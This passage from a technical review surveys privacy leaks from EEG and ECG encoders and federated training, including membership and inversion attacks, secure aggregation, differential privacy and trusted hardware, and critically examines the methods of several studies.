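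The researchers gave the attacker three levels of access. At the lowest level, the attacker gets one score per window. The score measures how well a masked autoencoder fills the gaps, or how closely a contrastive encoder's embeddings of two distorted copies of the window agree. An encoder may score better on people it was trained on. At the next level, the attacker trains a small network on summaries of these scores, using people already known to be in or out of the training data. At the highest level, the attacker gets the embeddings.

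The main measure is the AUC, here the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member. If three members score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three non-members score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the member has the higher score in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The table shows the AUC for attackers with embeddings. The paper doesn't report how many people were in each test, so the last column gives the smallest number of members that fits the detection rates. On the heart-failure data, for example, the rates are 0.143, 0.429 and 1.000, which match 1/7, 3/7 and 7/7, so the test had at least seven members.

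| Training data | SimCLR | TS2Vec | Masked, convolutional | Masked, transformer | Members tested (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-quality recordings | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.750 | 0.610 | 7 |
| Heart-failure patients | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.550 | 7 |
| Long-term monitoring | 0.750 | 0.680 | 0.520 | 0.510 | 3 |
| Arrhythmia patients | 0.680 | 0.660 | 0.550 | 0.540 | 23 |
| People with high blood pressure | 0.690 | 0.680 | 0.580 | 0.520 | 69 |

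On two small datasets, the attack separated members from non-members perfectly for both contrastive encoders. On the largest dataset, its AUC was between 0.52 and 0.69. At a false positive rate of 1%, it still found 27.5% of that dataset's members for TS2Vec and 5.8% for the masked transformer.

Withholding the embeddings doesn't always help. On the signal-quality data, the convolutional masked autoencoder leaked more through its score (an AUC of 0.944) than through its embeddings (0.750). Training a network on the scores lowered the AUC to 0.722. If there are too few people to train on, an attacker gains nothing from training a network and can use the raw score instead.

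### Whether the attack finds people or datasets

These results have a serious weakness because members and non-members differed in equipment, electrode position and health as well as in whether the encoder had trained on their data. The encoders had trained on nearly everyone in each dataset, so Wang and colleagues took non-members from other datasets.

The embedding attack is especially open to this problem. It averages each person's embeddings into one, $z_s$, and measures the distance to the five nearest people the attacker already knows to be members:

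$$\text{score}(s) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} \lVert z_s - z_j \rVert .$$

This formula does not depend on whether the encoder trained on person $s$. A patient recorded on the same equipment as the members but left out of training could score just as high. An encoder trained on none of these people might give the same result.

The original sampling rate alone could reveal which dataset a recording came from. All the recordings were converted to 250 Hz, but the blood-pressure recordings started at 128 Hz and the signal-quality recordings at 1,000 Hz. A signal sampled at 128 Hz can't contain frequencies above 64 Hz, and converting it to a higher rate doesn't restore them. An encoder could learn to detect that those frequencies are missing.

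Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem, including the possible effect of resampling. They say that a high score does not mean a person has been identified. Elsewhere in the paper they say that mixing datasets removes trivial dataset cues, which is hard to reconcile with this. They also argue that recognising the contributing hospital or dataset is a privacy risk. It can be, if the dataset covers only people with one disease. But if a hospital has recorded 10,000 patients and trained an encoder on 15 of them, an attack that recognises the hospital's equipment would flag all 10,000 as training patients, and would be wrong about 99.85% of them.

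The groups are also too small to establish a false positive rate of 1%. A perfect ranking of seven members and seven non-members would happen by luck only once in 3,432 tries, so the attack certainly detected something. But even if it correctly classified all seven non-members, its true false positive rate could be as high as 35%, at 95% confidence. The paper's "attacker advantage" is meant to be the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, but the paper always subtracts exactly 0.01, the intended false positive rate, instead of a measured one.

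So the AUC of 1.000 is weak evidence that encoders memorise individuals, and it comes from encoders trained on a handful of people. A company could test its own encoder much better before release by holding out some people from every hospital before training and using them as the non-members. It could also train a second encoder without one hospital's data and run the attack on both encoders using that hospital's patients. If the attack works equally well on both, it is detecting which hospital the data came from rather than whether a person was in the training set.

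### What EEG embeddings reveal about people outside the training data

A membership test concerns only people whose data trained the model, but embeddings can also expose people whose recordings are processed later. In *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking*, Tai (2026) studied this using three published EEG encoders (BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT) without training them further.

The attacker in this study has some EEG windows and their embeddings, and trains a decoder to predict each window's power spectrum (signal strength at each frequency) from its embedding. The attacker then applies the decoder to the embeddings of new people. Tai measured success as the correlation between the predicted and true spectra, minus a baseline, which was the best correlation from random or shuffled embeddings. This baseline was close to zero.

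| Encoder and data | People | Correlation gain, unseen people | Known people identified | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIOT, movement task | 20 | 0.40 | 95% | 0.53 |
| LaBraM, movement task | 20 | 0.28 | 76% | 0.59 |
| EEGPT, movement task | 20 | 0.39 | 65% | 0.67 |
| LaBraM, sleep | 13 | 0.45 | 20% | 0.70 |
| LaBraM, laboratory task | 18 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.50 |
| LaBraM, children with epilepsy | 23 | 0.42 | 44% | 0.61 |

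The decoder worked on unseen people in every case, but the recovered spectra were rough. A correlation of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in the spectra, and 0.45 for about 20%. When the decoder had trained on other windows from the same people, the same attack's gain rose as high as 0.75. Tai did not recover any waveforms.

The fourth column shows how often the best of several attacks matched a window to the right person when the attacker already had named windows from everyone. Random guessing would be right 4% to 8% of the time. In the movement task, the named and unnamed windows came from the same run of the experiment, so the attack may have relied partly on how the cap sat that day. The movement-task result is therefore weaker evidence than the two-session EEG tests described earlier.

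The last column shows how well an attacker could tell which examples had trained a small classifier that Tai put on top of each encoder. The AUC was between 0.50 and 0.70. These results don't measure whether an attacker could tell whose data trained the encoders themselves. To test that, Tai would have had to retrain the encoders with and without certain people, and left that for later. The low AUCs are therefore no evidence that a hospital's EEG is safe if it was used to train one of these encoders.

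Tai gives most weight to a test in which a decoder built for one encoder also worked on another. A linear map converted the second encoder's embeddings into the first's, and the gain for unseen people averaged between 0.24 and 0.44 across the six pairings. This is good evidence that the three encoders store similar information. The result adds less to the privacy threat, because fitting the map requires running the same recordings through both encoders. An attacker who has those recordings can calculate their spectra and train a decoder for the second encoder directly.

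### Whether a power spectrum is private

Tai combines the tests into a release rule. The rule subtracts the strongest membership or identity result from the spectral gain and blocks the release if the remainder is clearly positive. It blocked all eight combinations Tai tested. But it subtracts an AUC from a correlation, and Tai concedes that the two have no common unit. The rule would also be hard for any useful encoder to pass. Sleep staging, seizure detection and movement decoding all depend on the power at particular frequencies, so an encoder that removed this information would fail at these tasks.

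Recovering a spectrum can harm someone mainly through what it implies about their health. Few people would mind a stranger knowing their average power at 10 Hz, but they might mind the stranger learning that their rhythm around that frequency has slowed, since this is a candidate marker of Alzheimer's disease.

Tai's sleep test comes closer to a real inference. Using LaBraM's embeddings from eight people, an attacker learned to predict the sleep stages of five others with a balanced accuracy of 50.9%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five stages. For the simpler choice between sleep and wake, balanced accuracy was 90.7%. Such predictions are the intended use if a company collects embeddings to score sleep, but they are a privacy leak if it collects them to control a game and the supplier that stores them can work out when each customer sleeps.

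An audit should start with traits that the task doesn't need, such as age, sex or a diagnosis, and compare what an attacker can infer about them with what the task's output already reveals, as Chen and Seita did for ECGs.

Tai also added random noise to the embeddings before release. At the strongest setting on the movement task, identification fell to between 17% and 26%, but the spectral gain for known people was still 0.22 to 0.35. An attacker who knew the noise level could still tell sleep from wake with a balanced accuracy of 81.7%, so embeddings with enough noise to hide a person's identity may still reveal much about what that person is doing.

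### How much of an embedding reflects the person

Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, measured how much embeddings vary between people and how much they vary with the label a clinician wants to predict. If $z_i$ is the embedding of window $i$, $\bar{z}_s$ the average for person $s$, who has $n_s$ windows, and $\bar{z}$ the average for everyone, then

$$\text{person share} = \frac{\sum_s n_s \lVert \bar{z}_s - \bar{z} \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert z_i - \bar{z} \rVert^2} .$$

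The label share is the same calculation with windows grouped by label. For example, if each embedding is a single number, Anna's windows might give 1 at rest and 3 during mental arithmetic, and Ben's 7 and 9. The overall average is 5, and the squared distances from it add up to 16 + 4 + 4 + 16 = 40. The personal averages are 2 and 8, each 3 away from the overall average, so the person share is (4 × 3²)/40 = 90%. The averages for rest and arithmetic are 4 and 6, each 1 away, so the label share is (4 × 1²)/40 = 10%.

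The study covered three encoders (LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE) on four datasets. The table gives the range across them before and after fine-tuning (further training on each dataset's labels).

| Label to predict | People | Person share, before | Label share, before | Person share, after | Label share, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rest or mental arithmetic | 36 | 27–30% | 1–2% | 45–60% | 3–10% |
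| Alzheimer's disease or healthy | 65 | 46–59% | 5–7% | 79–82% | 5–13% |
| Rested or sleep-deprived | 36 | 31–39% | 0.5–2% | 49–51% | 0.3% |
| Stressed or not | 14 | 18–21% | 1–3% | 53–81% | 2–3% |

Even random embeddings would show some person share, because any group of windows has its own average. With 36 people and 1,707 windows, that share would be 35/1,706, or about 2%. The measured shares before fine-tuning were 13 to 89 times the chance level. In the Alzheimer's data, the two shares overlap because a diagnosis never changes within a person. Each person in that data had only one recording, so the person share also includes the effects of that day's electrode placement and equipment noise.

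Fine-tuning raised the person share in all 12 combinations of encoder and dataset. This suggests a clinic should repeat its privacy tests after fine-tuning, even if the original encoder passed. The size of the rise is less certain because the researchers may have pooled embeddings from five fine-tuned models, each tested on different people, as they did in another part of the study. If so, differences between the models would count as differences between people.

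A large person share doesn't prove that an attacker can identify anyone, but a simple linear classifier did identify people from their embeddings, with a balanced accuracy of 59% to 99.5%. REVE was the most revealing encoder on every dataset. Part of the identity information lies in the overall slope of the power spectrum from low to high frequencies. Removing that slope from the EEG lowered identification accuracy by 9 to 19 points for LaBraM and CBraMod, though it stayed well above chance, and hardly changed it for REVE. This gives some support to Tai's concern about spectra, since some of the spectral information that embeddings preserve also helps to tell people apart.

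Lin and colleagues then erased from the embeddings every direction in which people's averages differed. Linear classifiers could no longer identify people, and prediction of the mental arithmetic label improved by 6 to 12 points. But a small neural network could still identify the person in 56% of windows from REVE's erased embeddings on the sleep-deprivation data, compared with 3% for guessing among the 36 people. For LaBraM and CBraMod the figure was 4% to 6%, so the method might offer some protection for those models. An owner who wants to use it for privacy should test it against nonlinear attackers and on data from a later session.

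### Reconstructing source-like signals

Anyone who receives the whole model can also use it for model inversion. The attacker starts with random noise, picks a class such as "seizure", and adjusts the noise until the model assigns that class a high probability. On its own, this method often produces a meaningless signal that the model still assigns to the chosen class.

Stored normalisation statistics make the result more realistic. A model with batch normalisation usually keeps the running mean and variance of each feature from its training data. *Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Yoo and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence that these statistics are specific to the dataset that produced them. Some methods therefore adapt a model to a new site by replacing only these values.

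An attacker can use the stored values as a description of the source data. Let $\mu_l$ and $\sigma_l^2$ be the values stored in layer $l$, and $\mu_l(x)$ and $\sigma_l^2(x)$ the values that a batch of invented signals $x$ produces there. The attacker looks for signals that minimise

$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_l \left( \lVert \mu_l(x) - \mu_l \rVert^2 + \lVert \sigma_l^2(x) - \sigma_l^2 \rVert^2 \right) ,$$

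where $L$ is small when the model assigns the chosen class $y$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the statistics matter. Suppose a feature in the first layer responds to 10 Hz activity and has a stored variance of 40. Invented signals with far too much or too little activity at 10 Hz then get a penalty. Deeper layers do the same for more complex patterns, such as the shape of a spike.

The result should resemble the source data in general, but it need not resemble any one person in it, because thousands of different groups of people could produce the same averages. The privacy risk grows as the group shrinks. If a model has updated its statistics while adapting to one patient, those statistics describe that patient. Recent data also count for more than older data. If each new batch gets a weight of 0.1, the last ten batches make up 65% of the stored value, so a developer should avoid finishing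 the training on one person's recordings.

Models that normalise using the new user's own trials, as in FedBS and SAFE, don't need these stored values. Leaving them out gives an attacker less information, but inversion can still work from the remaining weights.

### What an adapted model still knows about its source

The biosignal evidence so far concerns ECG encoders and EEG embeddings. The evidence here on models passed on through source-free adaptation comes from photographs and medical images, and may not apply to EEG or ECG.

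Devalapally, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether adapted models still recognise classes that are in the source data but missing from the target data. They adapted image classifiers to pictures in a new style, leaving out three classes, then tested the models on pictures of those classes in the same style. With a recent source-free method, the adapted models recognised 58% of these pictures in a collection of everyday objects, 90% in an office collection and 39% in a third, larger collection. With SHOT, the figures were 25%, 68% and 40%. SHOT keeps the output layer frozen, so the part of the model that names the missing classes does not change during adaptation.

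A model adapted from one hospital collection of chest X-rays to another recognised 16% of cases in the removed class and 37% in the remaining classes. The 16% figure varied widely between runs. This result is much weaker evidence than the one on office objects.

This shows that the model keeps an ability its new owner may not want or be allowed to use, but it doesn't expose a particular person in the source data. Devalapally and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic model trained on both mental and physical illness that moves to a hospital whose rules forbid the use of mental-health data. The risk there is to the new hospital's patients, whose conditions the model could infer. In other cases keeping the ability is desirable, as when a seizure detector adapted on data from a day without seizures still needs to recognise one.

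The researchers also propose a way to remove such classes. Their method uses a form of model inversion to generate an input that the model assigns to the unwanted class, then trains the model to give that input other labels while adapting to the new data. Recognition of the removed classes fell to 0% on all three object datasets, and accuracy on the rest dropped by at most about two percentage points. But a score of 0% shows only that the model no longer gives that answer. A recipient could test whether the model still holds information about the removed classes by attaching a new output layer and training it on a few labelled examples, and a clinic that needs to be sure should run this test.

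### Adapting without handing over the model

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2021) argued in *Domain Adaptation without Model Transferring* that anyone who intercepts a source model could run membership attacks on it, and proposed never sending the model. In their method, the target sends the source a set of pictures unrelated to either side's data. The source model returns only a class name for each, with no probabilities, and the target trains its own model on these labels. The target then alters the pictures to resemble its own data more closely, queries the source model again and retrains its model.

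Going without the source model can lower accuracy. On two datasets of everyday objects, the method averaged 81.3% and 66.3%, compared with 88.2% and 71.2% for SHOT, which has access to the whole model. The two methods were about equally accurate on an easier dataset.

Wu and colleagues also used a membership attack to compare their method with others that transfer the model. They tested only image classifiers, so their results are a poor guide to an EEG model trained on a few dozen people, each with hundreds of similar windows. A hospital considering this approach would have to run its own test.

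Returning only class names reveals less, but an attacker may still be able to tell whether someone was in the training data. A model is usually more accurate on the people it was trained on, so an attacker with many labelled windows from one person can count how many the model classifies correctly. If it scores 95% on that person and about 70% on similar patients, the person was probably in the training data. The altered queries could also reveal something about the target, because the method shapes them to match the target's signals. Before sending altered EEG queries, the hospital would need to check whether they can be matched to its patients.

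## Adding formal and cryptographic protection

Cryptography can hide each hospital's update from the server, but it doesn't reduce what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy adds noise during training, which limits what the updates and the model can reveal about any one person. The noise also lowers accuracy, sometimes severely when there are few patients.

### Secure aggregation: masks that cancel

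In secure aggregation, the server can compute the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. Suppose three hospitals have the single-number updates 4, 7 and 1. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One hospital in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Hospital | True update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
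|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +10 | +3 | | 17 |
| B | 7 | −10 | | +6 | 3 |
| C | 1 | | −3 | −6 | −8 |

The server adds 17, 3 and −8. The masks cancel and leave 12, the sum of the true updates.

Masks this small would still leak some information, since an update of 4 is more likely than an update of 4,000 to become 17. Real systems choose each mask at random, with equal probability, from a fixed range of whole numbers and let the results wrap around, like the hours on a clock. If the range is 0 to 99 and the mask is 98, an update of 4 becomes 2. Every result from 0 to 99 is equally likely whatever the update was, so a masked number on its own carries no information about the update.

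Rajabi and Toorani (2026), in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data*, built a secure aggregation system for a 60,034-parameter network that classifies ten-second EEGs as normal or abnormal. The system rounds each parameter to one of about 4 million levels and adds the results in a range of about 4.3 billion values, so even a sum over 70 clients doesn't wrap around. It also masks each client's number of recordings, which plain federated averaging discloses.

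The hospitals agree on their masks through the server without revealing the masks to it. Each hospital publishes one key and keeps a matching key private. Any two hospitals can then calculate the same secret, each using its own private key and the other's public key.

### Dropouts and collusion

If hospital C goes offline after the other two have sent their numbers, the server's total is 17 + 3 = 20, but the true sum is 11. The extra 9 comes from the two masks that C's number would have cancelled. To prepare for this, each hospital splits its private masking key into shares at the start and gives one to each of several other hospitals, called its neighbours. A set number of shares is enough to rebuild the key, and fewer reveal nothing about it. The server collects enough shares of C's key, recalculates the masks of 3 and 6, and subtracts them.

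This creates a new risk if C's −8 was only late, because the server could now add 9 to it and read C's update. Each hospital therefore adds a second mask of its own and distributes shares of that too. The server collects shares of the second mask for hospitals that stayed and shares of the masking key for those that dropped out, but it must never get both for the same hospital.

Collusion can defeat this rule. With ten clients, Rajabi and Toorani gave each client five neighbours and required three shares to rebuild a secret, so a server that colluded with three of a hospital's neighbours could rebuild both of its secrets. In the basic version of the protocol, a lying server would need only one accomplice. It could tell two honest neighbours that the hospital had stayed and two others that it had dropped out, then use the accomplice's share of each secret to reach three. A stronger version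 guards against this by having clients sign statements about who took part and release their shares only after receiving enough signed acknowledgements.

No protocol can protect a hospital's update if all the others collude, because they can subtract their own updates from the total. If the total is 12 and hospitals A and B submitted 4 and 7, they can work out that C submitted 1. With only two hospitals, each can work out the other's update. A server could also ask four hospitals to train a model, then ask three of them to repeat the same training step. If their training has no random element, the difference between the two sums is the fourth hospital's update.

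### The cost of masking

Rajabi and Toorani measured how long the server's aggregation stage took over 100 rounds of training.

| Protocol | 10 clients | 40 clients | 70 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.2 s | 0.5 s | 0.9 s |
| Masks between all pairs | 11 s | 179 s | 814 s |
| Masks between neighbours only | 9 s | 25 s | 49 s |
| Neighbours, with checks on the server | 26 s | 48 s | 76 s |

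For a few hospitals, either way of choosing pairs is fast enough. With ten clients, the neighbour version sent about 2.5 MB per round, only slightly more than the 2.4 MB needed for ten unprotected updates of this size. But complete runs took about 55% longer than unprotected ones, which amounts to almost an hour for ten clients. The masking calculations took only a few seconds of that. Most of the delay probably comes from extra message exchanges and the simulation software, so a real network could be faster or slower.

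Masking should hardly affect accuracy, because the masks cancel exactly. The experiment can't confirm this, because the researchers did not keep the accuracy results from the unprotected runs. It also ran on one computer, without deliberate dropouts or a dishonest server. Hospitals would need to test recovery from dropouts before relying on masking.

An optional extension lets clients check the server's arithmetic. A third party, the notary, collects five check values from each client and publishes their totals, which must match the sum the server announces. This check doubles the traffic and wouldn't catch a server that left a hospital out of both the sum and the list of participants.

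### What the sum still reveals

Secure aggregation hides each hospital's individual contribution, but it does not protect information that can be recovered from the sum of those contributions, including the effect that a patient with a rare rhythm may have on some parameters.

A server that alters the model so that one unit responds to a single trial can also recover that trial despite the masks. If no other trial in any hospital activates the unit, the others add zero to its gradients, and the sum reveals the trial as clearly as the hospital's own update would have. The waveform might identify the patient, even though the sum does not show which hospital the trial came from.

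Rajabi and Toorani do not claim to protect against inference from the finished model or against clients that sabotage the training. Masks can make sabotage harder to detect because the server can no longer inspect each update.

### The definition of differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two datasets that differ in one unit, such as one patient. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as training with added noise. It satisfies the definition if, for any two such datasets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible results,

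$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

With a small epsilon ($\varepsilon$), every result is almost as likely without the patient's data as with it. Delta ($\delta$) is a small allowance for failure, often one in 100,000. The limit holds against every attack, including ones nobody has invented yet, and later processing of the result cannot weaken it.

Epsilon also limits how well a membership test can work. Let $S$ be all the results that would lead an attacker to conclude that a patient was in the training data. The left side of the inequality is then the true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. The table shows the true positive rate this allows at a false positive rate of 1%.

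| Epsilon | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Largest share of members an attacker could find |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 55% |
| 10 | 22,026 | Almost 100% |

Real attacks often succeed far less than these limits allow. But an epsilon of 10 guarantees very little by itself, so anyone relying on it would also need to run attack tests.

Akyol and colleagues, whose federated ECG system adds noise to updates, say that the ratio of 55 at an epsilon of 4 is consistent with guidance on HIPAA's safe harbor. But the safe harbor rule lists identifiers to remove and sets no such ratio, so the ratio is not evidence that the model meets the rule.

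### Clipping, noise and accounting

Training with differential privacy changes each step in two ways. It first clips the gradient of every record, which means shrinking any gradient longer than a limit $C$ to that length. With a limit of 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). No record can then move the sum by more than $C$. The client next adds random noise to the sum and divides by the batch size $B$:

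$$\tilde{g} = \frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right) .$$

The last term in the brackets is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma C$ in every parameter. A larger $\sigma$ gives a smaller epsilon. Unusual recordings tend to produce large gradients, so clipping probably weakens learning from rare cases more than from common ones.

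Every step reveals a little more about the same people, so privacy losses accumulate over the rounds, but adding the epsilons overstates the total. Repeating a Gaussian release $T$ times reveals exactly as much as a single release with the noise divided by $\sqrt{T}$. In *Differentially Private EEG Feature Anonymization* (Sadiq and Toorani, 2026), noise of 14.9 gives an epsilon of 1 and noise of 2.0 gives an epsilon of 10. Since $14.9/\sqrt{55}$ is about 2.0, 55 releases with an epsilon of 1 each have a total epsilon of about 10 instead of 55.

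Software called a privacy accountant does this calculation during training. It can calculate a lower epsilon when each step uses only a random sample of the records. Training has to stop when the planned epsilon is used up, and a later run on the same patients adds to their total epsilon.

### One window or one patient

An epsilon means little without the unit it protects. Suppose a seizure detector is trained with an epsilon of 0.01 per five-second window, which is very strict for a single window. If a patient contributes 1,000 windows, or 83 minutes of EEG, the guarantee for that patient may be as weak as an epsilon of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10.

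To protect patients directly, the software has to combine all of a patient's windows into one gradient before clipping it. A hospital could instead use the recording as the unit of protection, which fully protects patients with one recording but gives weaker protection to those with several. This difference soon becomes very large for someone whose headband records every night.

### Why small cohorts pay more

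The noise must be large enough to hide the largest change one person could make to the sum, and that change doesn't depend on how many other people are included. Suppose the noise moves the sum by 5. An average over 1,000 patients then moves by 0.005, and an average over 10 patients moves by 0.5. If clipping limits each patient's contribution to 1, an error of 0.5 may make the 10-patient average useless.

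Federated learning requires more noise if the server can see separate updates, because each hospital must then add enough to protect its patients on its own. With ten hospitals, the combined noise in the sum is $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2, times as large as it would need to be if only the sum were visible. Secure aggregation would show the server only the sum, so each hospital could add about a third as much noise. The hospitals would need to add some extra noise in case of collusion, because colluding hospitals can subtract their own noise from the sum. Akyol and colleagues propose combining secure aggregation with added noise as future work. The noise would have to be in whole numbers, because the masks used in secure aggregation work only with whole numbers.

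### Accuracy at stated levels of epsilon

The table gives the results of one ECG study and two EEG studies, and the unit that each study protects. In Tai's study, the private component was a small classifier trained on EEG embeddings.

| Study and task | Unit protected | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyol and colleagues: abnormal ECGs (AUC) | One recording | 0.741 | 0.633 at epsilon 8; 0.610 at 4; 0.610 at 1 |
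| Sadiq and Toorani: epilepsy (balanced accuracy) | One patient | 67.5% | 50.0% at epsilon 10 |
| Tai: sleep or wake (balanced accuracy) | One training example | 91.2% | 91.1% at epsilon 8; 90.9% at 4; 64.2% at 1 |
| Tai: five sleep stages (balanced accuracy) | One training example | 39.1% | 38.8% at epsilon 8; 38.7% at 4; 22.8% at 1 |

Akyol and colleagues trained networks at ten simulated hospitals to reconstruct normal ECGs, so that a large reconstruction error marks a recording as abnormal. They recommend an epsilon of 4, but their two main networks have identical scores at epsilons of 4 and 1 on every accuracy measure in the comparison, including an AUC of 0.610. The researchers explain that the noise overwhelmed training, so the networks output roughly the average ECG whatever the input. Comparing each recording with an average ECG, without a neural network, might well score about the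 same. Choosing an epsilon of 4 over 1 therefore weakens privacy for almost no gain in accuracy, although a smaller set of runs had 4 slightly ahead, at 0.619 to 0.610.

They also report that the noise did not severely harm detection of any diagnostic group. But the AUCs for the four groups are between 0.45 and 0.50 even without noise. The overall AUC should be roughly a weighted average of the four, so it couldn't be 0.74 if these values were right. The claim about individual diagnoses needs a new test.

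Supervised training on far more data seems to tolerate noise better. According to Akyol and colleagues, the Alberta study by Agrawal and colleagues reached an AUC of about 0.81 with differentially private training on 1.56 million ECGs. The model predicted known diagnoses, a different task, so the gap can't be attributed to the amount of data alone.

Sadiq and Toorani used EEG recordings from 17 patients, five of whom had epilepsy. They summarised each patient's EEG in 363 numbers, such as the power in each frequency band, and added noise once to the resulting table. Because they released a separate row for each patient, averaging could not reduce the noise. At an epsilon of 10, which guarantees almost no privacy, the noise was still about 19 times as large as the signal, and the classifier labelled everyone as having epilepsy. Without noise, the classifier's plain accuracy was 70.6%, the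 same as always answering "no epilepsy". They tested each noise setting with only one random draw.

They also tried Laplace noise, but used 19 times too little for the stated epsilon. The run labelled 10 had an epsilon of about 190 by their own formula, and its accuracy was also poor. Even the Gaussian guarantee does not cover the whole process, because they scaled the features using medians and spreads calculated from the same patients without adding noise.

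Tai's results look much better, partly because the classifier was small and partly because the privacy guarantee applies to each window of data rather than each person. The study used about 20 windows per person for its sleep data. If the private training did too, an epsilon of 4 per window could be as weak as an epsilon of 80 per person.

For federated epilepsy recognition, Luo and colleagues (2025) clip gradients and add Gaussian noise to the model parameters before each client uploads them, as Sadiq and Toorani describe. Sun and colleagues list similar research on sleep staging. A hospital should convert each epsilon to the same unit, preferably one patient over all of training, before comparing the accuracy of such systems.

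### Venom: reconstructing images from noisy gradients

In *Venom* (AAAI 2026), Hu, Yuan and colleagues present an attack that they describe as breaking differential privacy. The attack applies the division formula for a fully connected layer, described earlier, to the noisy gradients of the last layer. It then averages the results from the classes with the strongest signal, smooths the average, and passes it to a network that turns such noisy features into images. The attacker trains this network on other images and simulated noise.

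At an epsilon of 1, the Venom attack succeeded on 72% of images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, compared with 30% for the best earlier attack. On larger photographs from ImageNet, Venom succeeded on 10%. An attack counted as successful if the reconstructed image scored above 0.5 for structural similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match.

The definition of differential privacy gives a strong reason to doubt that the noise provided an epsilon of 1 for each image. If Venom produces an image similar enough to count as a particular frog picture 72% of the time when the client trained on that picture, then under an epsilon of 1 it must also do so at least 72%/2.72 = 26% of the time when the client trained on a truck instead. So either about a quarter of the reconstructions would also count as a match for an unrelated picture, or the noise was too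 weak for the stated epsilon. Hu and colleagues do not report how often their reconstructions match the wrong picture.

The paper is also unclear about how much noise was added. One part divides the noise by the number of records a client holds, which suits an average over all those records. But the attack used gradients from single images, so noise scaled this way would be far too small. The algorithm for training the attack leaves out this division.

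The tests are still useful as a warning. Setting epsilon to 1 in a configuration file doesn't guarantee the intended privacy if the software protects a different unit or miscalculates the noise, and an attack like Venom can expose such errors. The warning also applies to systems that use an epsilon of 5 or 10, where the attack succeeded on 86% and 88% of CIFAR-10 images and the results don't contradict any theorem.

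Hu and colleagues acknowledge that Venom needs a fully connected final layer and performs worse when gradients are clipped aggressively or rounded to a few bits, or when epsilon is below 0.5. They also note that it needs a single client's update, which secure aggregation would hide, and cite a separate attack, Scale-MIA, for aggregated updates. They tested only images, so how much of an EEG or ECG such an attack could recover is unknown.

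### Private training of the last layer only

In Tai's audit of EEG encoders, training the sleep classifier with differential privacy at epsilons of 4 and 8 hardly changed the measured leakage of sleep stages, and Tai concludes that it failed to close this leak.

It could not have done so, because the embeddings come from the encoder, which this training did not change. The guarantee limited what the classifier could reveal about each example used to train it. It did not cover the people whose data trained the encoder, or a new person whose embedding is stored.

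The test also measures usefulness and leakage with almost the same number. The reported leakage appears to be the classifier's balanced accuracy minus the accuracy of a control that performs at about chance. For sleep and wake without noise, accuracy is 91.2% and leakage is 40.1 points, which implies a control accuracy of 51.1%. As long as the control stays near chance, leakage can fall only if the classifier becomes less accurate.

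Tai's practical warning still holds for a company that advertises "differentially private training" but applies it only to the last layer. Training the encoder with differential privacy would protect the people in its training data, but to protect a new person's embedding, the company would have to add noise to the embedding itself. It would then face the same problem as Sadiq and Toorani, because all the noise would have to be added to one person's numbers.

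### Encrypted computation and trusted hardware

Homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with numbers it can't read. A toy version hides a number $m$ by writing it as $2^m$. Multiplying the hidden forms of 4 and 7 gives $2^4 \times 2^7 = 2^{11}$, which is the hidden form of their sum. Anyone can undo this version by taking a logarithm, but real schemes make it infeasible to recover the number without a secret key.

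In a federation, the hospitals hold the key, the server adds up their encrypted updates, and the hospitals decrypt the sum. This hides the same information as masking and makes dropouts easier to handle, since there are no leftover masks to remove. But if all the hospitals share one key, any of them could give it to the server and expose everyone's updates. Splitting the key so that several hospitals must cooperate to decrypt anything reduces this risk.

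Encryption can make updates much larger. With the Paillier scheme and a 2,048-bit key, each encrypted number takes 512 bytes, so an update from Rajabi and Toorani's network would grow from 0.24 MB to about 31 MB. *BatchCrypt* (2020), a study of federated learning between organisations, also found that encryption increased traffic about a hundredfold and took up most of the training time. Its method packs many values into each encrypted number, which made training 23 to 93 times faster.

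More general encryption schemes can run a whole model on encrypted input. This would suit black-box adaptation, because the company that runs the source model could return an encrypted prediction without seeing the new patient's EEG. It takes much more computation than adding up updates, and the model's designers have to build it from operations the encryption supports, mainly addition and multiplication.

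Trusted hardware is usually much faster. The processor keeps the data and program in a protected area, called an enclave, that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. It also provides a signed statement of which program is running, which hospitals can check before they send an update. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most typical queries to large language models. Most of the delay came from moving data to and from the graphics processor, so a small EEG model might be affected differently.

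The hospitals then have to trust the chip's design and the people with physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract secret keys from protected areas on recent Intel and AMD processors, with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a server's operator has.

### Matching protection to the leak

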